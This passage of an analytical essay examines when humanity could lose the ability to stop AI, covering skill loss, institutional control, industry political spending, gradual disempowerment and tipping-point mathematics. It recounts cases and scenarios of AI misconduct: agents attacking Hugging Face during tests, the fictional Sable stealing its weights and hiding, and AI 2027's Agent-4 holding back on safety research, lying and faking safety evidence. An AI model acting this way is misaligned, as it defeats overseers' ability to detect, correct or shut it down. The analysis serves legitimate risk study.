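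The endoscopists' rate has a different problem, which is that it may not hold over longer periods. A decline of 21% in 12 weeks gives a forgetting rate of about 2% a week. If that continued, doctors would lose half their skill in 35 weeks and nearly 90% in two years. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held up after doctors began using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called it a reassuring signal. Doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons, but the study shows no sign of a 2% weekly loss.

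Park and colleagues' largest test uses maths scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. With three adjustable numbers, the model closely fits 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But they had no data on delegation to AI, so they used the share of people with internet access instead. Scores may have fallen for many other reasons, including curriculum changes and the Covid-19 pandemic, and they accept that the fit does not prove a cause. The fit also tests only the equation for skill. The threshold depends on how people decide to delegate, which the PISA data don't cover.

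### Could people learn the work again?

The claim that matters most for a point of no return is that lost skill does not come back. Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people give up AI completely, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears. The time they need to get from no skill to half of full skill is then

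t = ln(1.02 ÷ ε) ÷ (α × (1 + ε))

when ε is 0.01. With α at 0.05, this comes to about 92 steps.

The paper gives two answers for how long it takes to relearn half a skill. Its supplement gives about 2,000 steps, which seems to assume that people keep learning at their very slow starting speed, whereas in the equation they speed up as they gain skill. The main text gives 78 steps, close to the 92 from the equation. With β at 0.03, people who delegated everything would take about 100 steps to fall from full skill to a twentieth of it. So in this model, relearning half a skill takes about as long as losing nearly all of it. The simulation's steps have no fixed length. If a step is a week, 92 steps is less than two years, and if it is a month, just under eight years.

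The result also depends heavily on ε, which Park and colleagues chose rather than measured. When they raise it from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery takes only 28 steps. A low value may suit people who have to rediscover a skill by themselves, but not a pupil with a good teacher. Most children learn to read and do arithmetic from nothing within a few years because other people already can. Park and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend protecting training programmes, apprenticeships and written instructions to keep ε high.

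A separate model by Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, shows more clearly what keeps people in the low-skill state. It too has two stable states when people delegate more whenever AI outperforms them. But if something holds delegation at a fixed share p, only one stable state remains, and skill settles at

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δ × p)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ at 2, people who delegate 80% of their work end up with a skill of 0.11, and those who delegate half end up with 0.33. If they delegate nothing, skill returns to 1 from any starting level above zero.

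In this model, people stay unskilled because the AI always does the job better than they can, so they never practise enough to catch up. A better AI makes this harder to escape, because people need more skill before their own work compares well with the AI's. A rule limiting delegation would let them rebuild their skills, though the work would be worse for a while. A government that can make such a rule and keep to it can therefore reverse the loss, even if no individual worker or company would choose to be the first to delegate less.

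Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate their model to real workers either, so a government can't use it to estimate how long retraining would take. Both models treat a population as a single level of skill or as a set of similar people, and neither represents teachers separately. In practice, the number of teachers could matter more than the average skill level. Suppose 1% of doctors could still read scans unaided, and each trained five others a year. If the newly trained doctors could also teach, the share would reach 6% after one year and 36% after two. If no such doctors were left, the rest would have to learn from textbooks and recordings, or from the AI before they switched it off.

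A profession would take a long time to lose everyone who could teach others to work without AI. The Polish endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and the least experienced had eight. Even if a profession stopped teaching people to work without AI today, some of its members would remember how for decades, though they would need practice to do it well. A country with several years to withdraw could rely on them to retrain their colleagues, but one that had to run its hospitals without AI next week would have only the people who had kept up their skills.

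## When could nobody with the power to stop AI decide to do so?

At the political point of no return, a country could switch off a dangerous AI system and manage without it, but nobody in charge is able to make that decision.

### What a decision to stop requires

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people are in a position to decide to do so. An off switch is little use if the engineer who notices a problem has no authority to press it and the director who has that authority never hears about the problem.

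To make the decision, those people need four things:

- information about the problem;
- authority to stop the system, and not just to recommend stopping it;
- independence from anyone who could punish them for saying no;
- time to act before the consequences become irreversible.

OpenAI had only some of these when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had authority over its own tests, but it took nearly two months to understand the first warning signs, so the information came too late. No one independent of the company could have ordered a stop either. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

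In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as if they were employees. OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and a supervisor can go from asking questions to giving orders. The evaluators would have information but no authority to give orders. Even that authority may not be enough. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

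Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting their proposals. They admit that none of the theories they draw on proves the proposals would work. But the four requirements are a reasonable checklist for governments as well as companies.

The European Commission meets more of these conditions than most. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). It doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents are the first test of its enforcement of the rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission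 works too slowly to stop a runaway agent, but it could act in time against a model that a company planned to sell for a year. It could keep that model out of Europe but not stop an American company from training it.

### Industry money and public opinion

An industry can keep governments from gaining authority over it by spending on elections to make lawmakers afraid to vote for regulation. In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry-backed super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

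Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had written an AI regulation bill, ran for Congress in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that the two leading AI political networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. More than 40% of that, $21.3 million, went on supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. Leading the Future, whose main funders include an OpenAI executive or investors in the company, also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

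A lawmaker who watched that race might well have decided to leave AI alone. But the spending also drew attention to the issue, as Bores said afterwards. By October the super PACs faced a backlash from both parties and were changing tactics, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

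Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it was one of the networks spending on these elections. Candidates also lose for many reasons unrelated to AI. The results show that the industry can't reliably buy elections. We can learn less from them about its influence between elections, when lobbyists meet lawmakers and few voters are watching.

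AI itself could damage public debate more than advertising does, as in Kokotajlo's example of factions so tribal that they ignore every warning. A government might then have accurate information about a danger and be unable to convince anyone. American opinion on AI did not look that divided in 2026. A survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), found that 64% of adults held that view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties thought it was developing too fast, despite a well-funded campaign against regulation. The 64% figure does not measure how much people would give up to slow AI down.

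### Rivals who are afraid to stop first

A government may have the legal power to stop AI but feel unable to use it because a rival would carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that AI companies and countries can each slow their own work but not anyone else's. Amodei called for a slower pace but wrote that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down.

Whether a rival's decision matters this much depends on what each side expects to gain. Say a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

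| | Rival stops | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Government stops | 10 | 0 |
| Government carries on | 6 | 4 |

If the government thinks the rival will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 10q on average and carrying on is worth 6q + 4(1 − q). Stopping is better when

10q > 4 + 2q

which means that q must be above one half. This government would like both sides to stop, but will not do so unless it thinks the rival will probably stop too. Inspections can provide that confidence. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites.

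If the government believes that carrying on alone would give it a decisive lead, the 6 becomes 12. Carrying on is then better whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival no longer helps. An agreement would also need to impose a penalty worth more than 2 on a country that carried on after the other had stopped.

Neither case is a point of no return by itself, because new leaders, better inspections or a serious accident could change the numbers, though large investments make them harder to change. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which commit it for years. A company with bills of that size is less free to stop than one that only has to close a laboratory.

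### When states no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of AI without any AI system seeking power or making a dramatic jump in ability. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people. One is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The other is that these systems need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. Every society so far has had this need, so its importance is easy to miss.

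People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so businesses do well by supplying it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and by Kulveit and colleagues' measure, labour has received about 60% of output for more than a century. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff will lose customers to one that replaces them with AI. Companies can also copy a trained AI system in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Students who expect AI to take a job will not train for it, which leaves employers even more dependent on AI.

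People could become richer during this change while having less say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

Culture also depends on people to pass on beliefs and customs. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of the content in circulation. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message and keep the most persuasive ones, faster than people learned to resist them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds that people working with AI might produce work that no longer reflects human values, yet still outcompete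 people working alone because they were more efficient.

States depend on citizens in three main ways. They need taxes from people's work, so they have a reason to educate workers and keep them productive. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. They also need officials and judges, who use their own discretion when they apply the law. A state that taxed AI companies, policed its streets with machines and let AI draft and interpret its laws would not need its citizens for any of this. Elections could continue, but the government would have less to fear if it ignored the results.

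One of these systems might correct another, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this could fail. First, one system's influence on another can spread harm as easily as correct it. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could use theirs to promote more automation, which would raise their profits further.

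Second, a repair can move the problem somewhere else. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. If they asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI, the state would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more control over the state instead would make policy depend more on a culture that AI was helping to shape.

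Finally, companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to rely on AI. A company gains profits, a government gains strength against its rivals, and a lonely person gains a patient companion. None of them has to want people in general to lose influence. But if people lose influence over the economy, government and culture together, they will have too little left in any one of them to regain it in the others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the loss could become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

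American workers' share of national income has fallen, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). The 60% in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is a different measure, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that labour has lost ten points. The share could also have fallen for reasons other than AI, and a workforce that earns about half the country's income still has plenty of leverage.

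Oil-rich "rentier states", which get more of their income from selling a resource than from taxes, suggest how a state might behave when it needs its people less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman share much of their oil wealth through public jobs and subsidies. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and there has not yet been a state that needed none of these.

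### Who would be left in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the human owners of companies and data centres. Governments could tax any money that AI systems earned for themselves. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI for advice, and would be few enough to agree on a way to keep control. The post estimates that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its owners intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

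This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, provided that the AI is truthful. According to the post, the danger is much more plausible if AI systems are somewhat misaligned, because the people at the top would then be relying on bad advice. The objection offers ordinary citizens little comfort, because even if a few owners might still be able to stop AI, nobody else could make them do it.

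A small group could also take power deliberately. Coups have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn the government. If each participant has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others, a plot with n participants stays secret with probability

0.99^n

With 500 participants, that chance is less than 1%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, it would be about 82%. After taking power, the group could use AI to watch its opponents and replace officials who refused to cooperate.

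The calculation assumes that AI could run the weapons, communications and administration, and that it would obey the plotters. Armies and police forces still rely on people for most of this work. A government can also make a coup harder by requiring several people in separate organisations to approve the use of its most powerful systems.

A successful coup would not necessarily make AI unstoppable. One reader of Alfour's essay imagined an AI executive using a specialised system to help take over a nuclear-armed country, then freezing AI development. Under the definition based on plans, the old government's chance of changing course would fall to almost nothing, while the new government's would rise. But rulers who had won power with AI and needed it to control the population would have good reason to keep it.

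### Is there a threshold for institutions?

Governments can also lose the staff who would know how to take decisions back from AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) links this to policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow dangers. Each crisis pulls experts away from long-term work, and officials hand more decisions to AI to save time. Eventually an institution passes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding its expertise would cost so much more than using AI that it would never choose to rebuild.

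Sahoo models an institution's capacity to challenge AI's decisions, C, as

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates. The erosion caused by delegation, δ, is normally 0.08. The loss from disuse, α, is 0.09 and applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, leaving about 16% after ten years and 6% after fifteen. Sahoo puts the threshold 15 to 20 years away under the normal values, and 8 to 50 years away under other values.

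The equation gives no good reason to believe in the threshold. It has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. If delegation continues, capacity will eventually drop below any threshold Sahoo sets. The equation therefore guarantees that a threshold appears under every set of values, which Sahoo treats as a robust finding. Sahoo also reports that stronger protections would let capacity recover, but capacity cannot recover under this equation.

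The historical evidence is no better. Sahoo finds that American federal spending on prevention, such as planning and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never returned to its earlier level. But Sahoo describes the $150 billion as about 86% of federal spending. The government spent more than $2.5 trillion that year, so the real share was roughly 5%. In any case, Congress could raise the spending again in its next budget. An institution might well lose the knowledge it needs to supervise its AI, but Sahoo's work doesn't show when that would happen or that it would be permanent.

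### Would people let this happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, people lose influence and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly for limits on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers.

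Jedlička expects societies to split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out because of it. The conflict could begin before AI has taken most jobs, because people react to what they expect. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. Predicting that AI will take control could therefore help prevent it from doing so. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the United States, Europe and China have different institutions, which would probably lead to different outcomes.

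Events in 2026, including the backlash against the super PACs and a lawsuit seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, give this criticism some support. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a government that crushed a revolt might end up stronger, and that the gradual pattern could continue for a long time before any revolt.

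Kulveit and colleagues' paper already contains a partial answer. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. AI could remove both advantages and help a state stop protests before they grew. Jedlička thinks they mention conflict only in passing, but both sides could be right about different periods. As a rough illustration, let A be the share of work done by AI. If anger grows in proportion to A and workers' leverage in proportion to the share they still do, the pressure on a government is

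A × (1 − A)

This is 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, 0.25 when it does half, and 0.09 again when it does 90%. On these assumptions, resistance is strongest when AI does about half the work. People who waited until nearly everyone had lost a job would have much less power to resist, even though they would have more reason to.

### Can political will disappear for good?

In the essay behind *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, Alfour ties the soft point of no return to a lack of "geopolitical will", but as a reader objected, that will can come back. Alfour thought it had become inconceivable for one country to lead a fight against superintelligence alone, and asked how that might happen.

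The reader offered several scenarios. Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped, demand international talks and threaten nuclear war. If AI caused mass unemployment and the state did too little to help, voters might elect a party that opposed AI, or frightened politicians might change their positions. Military officers might seize power with a promise to stop AI. The reader didn't find any of these pleasant or claim that any would succeed, but they show that one government's lack of interest today proves little about the next ten years.

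Donald Trump's AI policy has already changed once. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece hostile to the president, he removed barriers to AI development in January 2025 and tried that December to stop states from regulating it. By March 2026, with elections approaching and discontent growing, he was accepting some regulation on the issues that most worried the public. The change was limited and the goal was still American dominance in AI, but it shows that public pressure could still move a government that had strongly favoured the industry.

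Alfour's answer was that he meant a lasting loss of will, not a temporary one. A simple calculation separates the two. Assume that no government wants to stop AI now, but that each year there is a 20% chance that one will. The chance that this happens within five years is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

Now assume that the yearly chance halves every year, because companies gain more influence and officials come to rely on AI for advice. The chance that a government ever decides to stop AI is then only about 35%. In both cases, no government has yet decided to stop AI, but only in the second does the chance that one ever will fall each year.

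Nobody can measure that yearly chance directly, but the signs in 2026 did not suggest it was close to zero. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, many candidates backed by industry money lost, and the Commission had new powers. Those powers matter because they remain in law after public interest fades, so officials can use them later without having to win the argument again.

Even if the will to stop AI is certain to return eventually, it may return too late. If a country has a steady 20% chance each year of deciding to stop AI, and only two years before it loses the technical means to do so, it has a 36% chance of deciding in time. The reader who proposed an election victory for opponents of AI wrote that "4 years is like infinity" at the speed AI is developing, and democracies may wait that long for the next election.

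## Which of these points would come first?

To change the course of AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, enforce the decision and bear its cost. If they permanently lose the ability to do any one of these, they can no longer change its course, even if they can still do the other three. A government with good inspectors, public support and money to spare will not stop a system that it wrongly believes is harmless.

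The point of no return is the date of the earliest permanent loss. Suppose that in 2031 a country loses the political will to stop AI, and in 2035 it permanently loses the technical means. Its point of no return is 2031, unless the will returns in, say, 2033, in which case the first loss was temporary and the point of no return is 2035.

Strictly, this gives the latest possible date, because several weaknesses can add up before people have lost anything outright. If a plan has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four steps, given that it got through the ones before, its overall chance is

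0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Anyone who wants at least an even chance no longer has a plan, although people could probably still do each of the four things.

### When one ability can make up for another

Whether people will decide to act is hard to separate from whether they can bear the losses that acting would cause. A frightening accident can make voters accept losses they had refused, and a backup system can reduce the losses to a level they already accept. The important point is the one after which the losses will always exceed what voters are willing to accept.

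Strong political will can make up for other weaknesses too. A government prepared to register every chip can enforce a halt for longer, and one prepared to act on suspicion needs less proof. But it cannot help against a system that can defeat every attempt to turn it off.

Alfour expects people to become unwilling to turn AI off before they become unable to, which would leave a period when they could turn it off but won't. By definition, the soft point can't come after the hard point, because any plan that people would accept is also one they could carry out. But the two points could come at the same moment. On the opposing view, there may be no period between them, because AI could end human control while people could still easily do without it.

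### Alfour's case

People may refuse to give up a system as soon as it is useful to them. To make them *unable* to turn it off, the system would have to outwit or overpower everyone who tried, which takes much more ability. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, so many users missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers. GPT-4o had not resisted its withdrawal. This is a minor case, since it concerned one product and OpenAI could still withdraw the model later.

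Alfour also thinks political will has declined, though he bases this on his impression of world politics rather than a measurement. In his view, any Western country could once have chosen to lead a fight against the big technology companies.

Alfour considers the soft point about as hard to recover from as the hard one. People at the soft point still have a working off switch and could change their minds, but they may not do so until the switch no longer works. The shorter the gap between the two points, the closer Alfour is to being right, and the less it matters which came first.

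### Losing control of a system that society doesn't need

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case for a sudden loss of control in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose or check the resulting goals. In their view, a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that have no place for people, and would beat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat "a cavalry regiment from 1825". Their argument doesn't require people to depend on AI first.

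In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable acts soon after its training ends, when only hundreds of companies have adopted it. It steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors and starts a pandemic. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Society could give up Sable without losing much, but nobody knows that it should.

The Spectator's review of the book notes that a machine which still had to trick or bribe people would be vulnerable, because they could switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could first copy itself so widely that no one could do so.

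They are more hopeful than Alfour about political will. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they write that stopping "might not even be all that hard" and that the main obstacle is that world leaders don't recognise the danger. On this view, governments could still find the will to act at any time until somebody builds a superintelligence, after which acting would no longer help.

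Kraus doubts that a sharp line would separate systems that are safe to study from "the first AIs powerful enough to constitute a point of no return". If AI abilities grow in smaller steps, developers can use each generation to make the next one safer. The public would also see job losses, scams and other harm along the way, and might demand action. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds badly to shocks, but Kraus thinks that claim would need a book of its own.

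In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet the world has no meaningful AI regulation and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus found this combination implausible, and events have partly supported that view. By late 2026 the European Commission could restrict a model's access to the market, and the public had heard about AI agents breaking into companies, but no government had halted AI development.

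### The vote in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, the outcome depends on one vote. The leading American AI company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as though it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity suggest it thinks about deception and takeover unusually often. The evidence is not conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

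A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would have turned the first ending into the second.

Society does not yet depend on Agent-4 when the committee votes. AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment is still within its historical range and the public has no access to Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, questions them separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to the older Agent-3. Having that model ready makes the decision easier, though four of the ten members still vote against slowing down.

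In the other ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. The scenario gives December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-5 to the public until mid-2028, so people lose control months before the wider economy can depend on Agent-5.

Yet in December 2027 people could probably still shut Agent-5 down. They don't, because it has faked the evidence that it is safe, and because the senior officials who talk to it for hours each day would hate to lose it. This partly supports Alfour, since people become unwilling to shut it down before they become unable to. But only a few powerful people are unwilling, and they have been deceived about its safety, so the first permanent loss is the ability to notice the problem.

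The scenario makes the decision easier by putting one company far ahead of its American rivals. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two of those rivals are only a month behind, and OpenBrain no longer simply shuts Agent-4 down after discovering that it is misaligned. With three companies so close, one committee's vote would not be enough to slow AI development.

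### What the disagreement depends on

David Krueger (2026), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks people could lose power either quickly to a rogue AI or gradually. In either case, he wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. But the order matters to anyone choosing between, say, better monitoring inside AI companies and backup systems for hospitals. Which comes first depends mainly on how fast AI improves, how openly a misaligned system would act and how quickly society adopts AI.

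If AI goes from useful to overwhelming within a year or two, people will have little time to become dependent on it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. Their example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But unlike a takeover, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise it by playing against itself.

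METR tracks AI progress on a wider range of work by measuring the length of the tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a person. Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project had estimated that this length was doubling every 5.5 months, or growing about 4.5-fold a year. In 2026 they shortened their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months. Doubling every 4 months means growing eightfold a year.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect abilities to improve quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's measure relies mostly on tasks that are easy to check, so its findings and theirs can both be true. Staying hidden from determined investigators for months is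 open-ended work, so there is reason to doubt that present systems could suddenly end human control. But Kapoor and colleagues call these their first results and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

A misaligned system that misbehaved openly would give people a reason to act before they depended on it. Agent-4 stays hidden because it gains more from OpenBrain's trust than it would from escaping. The real agents in the Hugging Face incident made little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to begin investigating. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) stresses that the public learned only in August that the problem was much worse than OpenAI's first account had implied.

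The incident therefore counts against the assumption that people will notice a system that doesn't hide. But it supports Kraus's point about visible harm, because the disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests and the European Commission to question both companies. A more careful system might have left them nothing to investigate.

### Would institutions slow everything down?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects on society more than the technology's abilities do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. If most industries resemble medicine, society will come to depend on AI slowly and the economic point will come late. Governments are slow too, so their response to a dangerous system could also be delayed. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform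 and society to become better at withstanding harm instead of relying mainly on aligned models.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Hardly anyone would give up electricity, but operators can still switch off power stations. If AI follows the same pattern, people will become unwilling to switch it off before they become unable to, and they may never become unable to. The comparison is less reassuring for a system like Agent-4, which can copy itself or mislead its developers before any hospital or regulator has approved its use.

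The blogger Scott Alexander expects institutions to accept AI sooner. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander predicts that AI will first succeed in jobs that need no government approval, and that this success will persuade the regulators of other jobs. Even so, Alexander thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. Alexander gives a 25% chance that it will take less than a year to get from AI able to do nine in ten office and professional jobs to AI that clearly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field, a 50% chance that it will take less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten.

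A country could become dependent well before AI had finished spreading, for example if its hospitals and power grid began using AI early. To see how the two speeds interact, suppose again that giving up AI would cost 2% of a year's output when Alexander's period begins, and that a disaster would cost 200%. The last column shows Alexander's chances, estimated by linear interpolation for the years between the published figures.

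| Cost of giving up AI doubles every | Believed chance of disaster | Years until people refuse to pay | Chance that superhuman AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 2.3 | 36% |
| 2 years | 5% | 4.6 | 53% |
| 2 years | 20% | 8.6 | 69% |
| 4 years | 5% | 9.3 | 72% |

These costs are invented, and a superhuman system would not necessarily be able or inclined to resist a shutdown. Under these assumptions, though, fast adoption makes it more likely that people become unwilling to give AI up before superhuman AI arrives, while slower adoption or greater alarm makes it more likely that superhuman AI arrives first. Moving from the top row to the bottom gives a country another seven years in which it can afford to give AI up, without bringing the technical point any closer. The extra time helps only if the country notices the danger while it can still turn the system off.

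## Would the point be a sharp moment or a gradual loss?

Asking which point comes first assumes that each one has a date. People who doubt this may mean that the causes build up slowly, that the chance of recovery falls slowly, or that "too late" has no exact beginning.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A bridge can rust for forty years and then collapse in seconds. If a country closed all its medical schools tomorrow, the cause would be sudden, but the country would lose its doctors over decades as they retired. No single retirement would mark the moment when too few doctors were left to train replacements, so the boundary would also be vague.

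### How a slow process can end suddenly

Mathematicians study failures like the bridge's with a very simple equation:

dx/dt = x² + r

Here x is the state of a system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and r is the outside pressure on it. When r is negative, x has two balance points, at −√(−r) and +√(−r). It settles at the lower one if it starts below the upper one, and grows faster and faster towards infinity if it starts above the upper one. As r rises, the two balance points move closer together until they meet and vanish at r = 0, which is the tipping threshold. If r stays above zero, x grows towards infinity wherever it starts.

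Suppose r is −0.04 and x rests at its lower balance point, −0.2. At time 0, r jumps to 0.01, just past the threshold. From then on

x = 0.1 × tan(0.1t − 1.107)

and x runs away at about t = 26.8. For more than half of that time, little seems to happen. Between t = 3.2 and t = 18.9, x only creeps from −0.1 to 0.1.

Now suppose someone resets r to −0.04. The upper balance point returns to 0.2, so x falls back to safety only if the reset comes before x passes 0.2, at t = 22.1. This point of no return comes after the tipping threshold is crossed, when more than four-fifths of the time between the crossing and the runaway has passed.

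A stronger reset works for longer, but not by much. Setting r to −1, a pull 25 times as strong, puts the upper balance point at 1, which x reaches at t = 25.8. All that extra force buys less than four units of time. The table shows how strong the pull has to be at different times:

| Time of the reset | x at that time | Pull needed, compared with −0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 | 0.20 | the same |
| 24 | 0.35 | 3 times |
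| 25 | 0.56 | 8 times |
| 26 | 1.28 | 41 times |
| 26.5 | 3.58 | 320 times |

Near the end, the force needed is about 1 divided by the square of the time left, so waiting until half of that time has passed quadruples it.

This is an illustration, not a model of AI. Nobody knows what x and r would measure, and the units of time don't stand for months or years. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies this kind of mathematics to AI. It suggests that the pressure might be the compute used in training, how independently AI systems act, or the strength of attacks on their safeguards, but treats the choice as an open question. The equation proves only that a loss can be sudden even after the system has changed slowly for a long time.

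### Breaking time and safe overshoots

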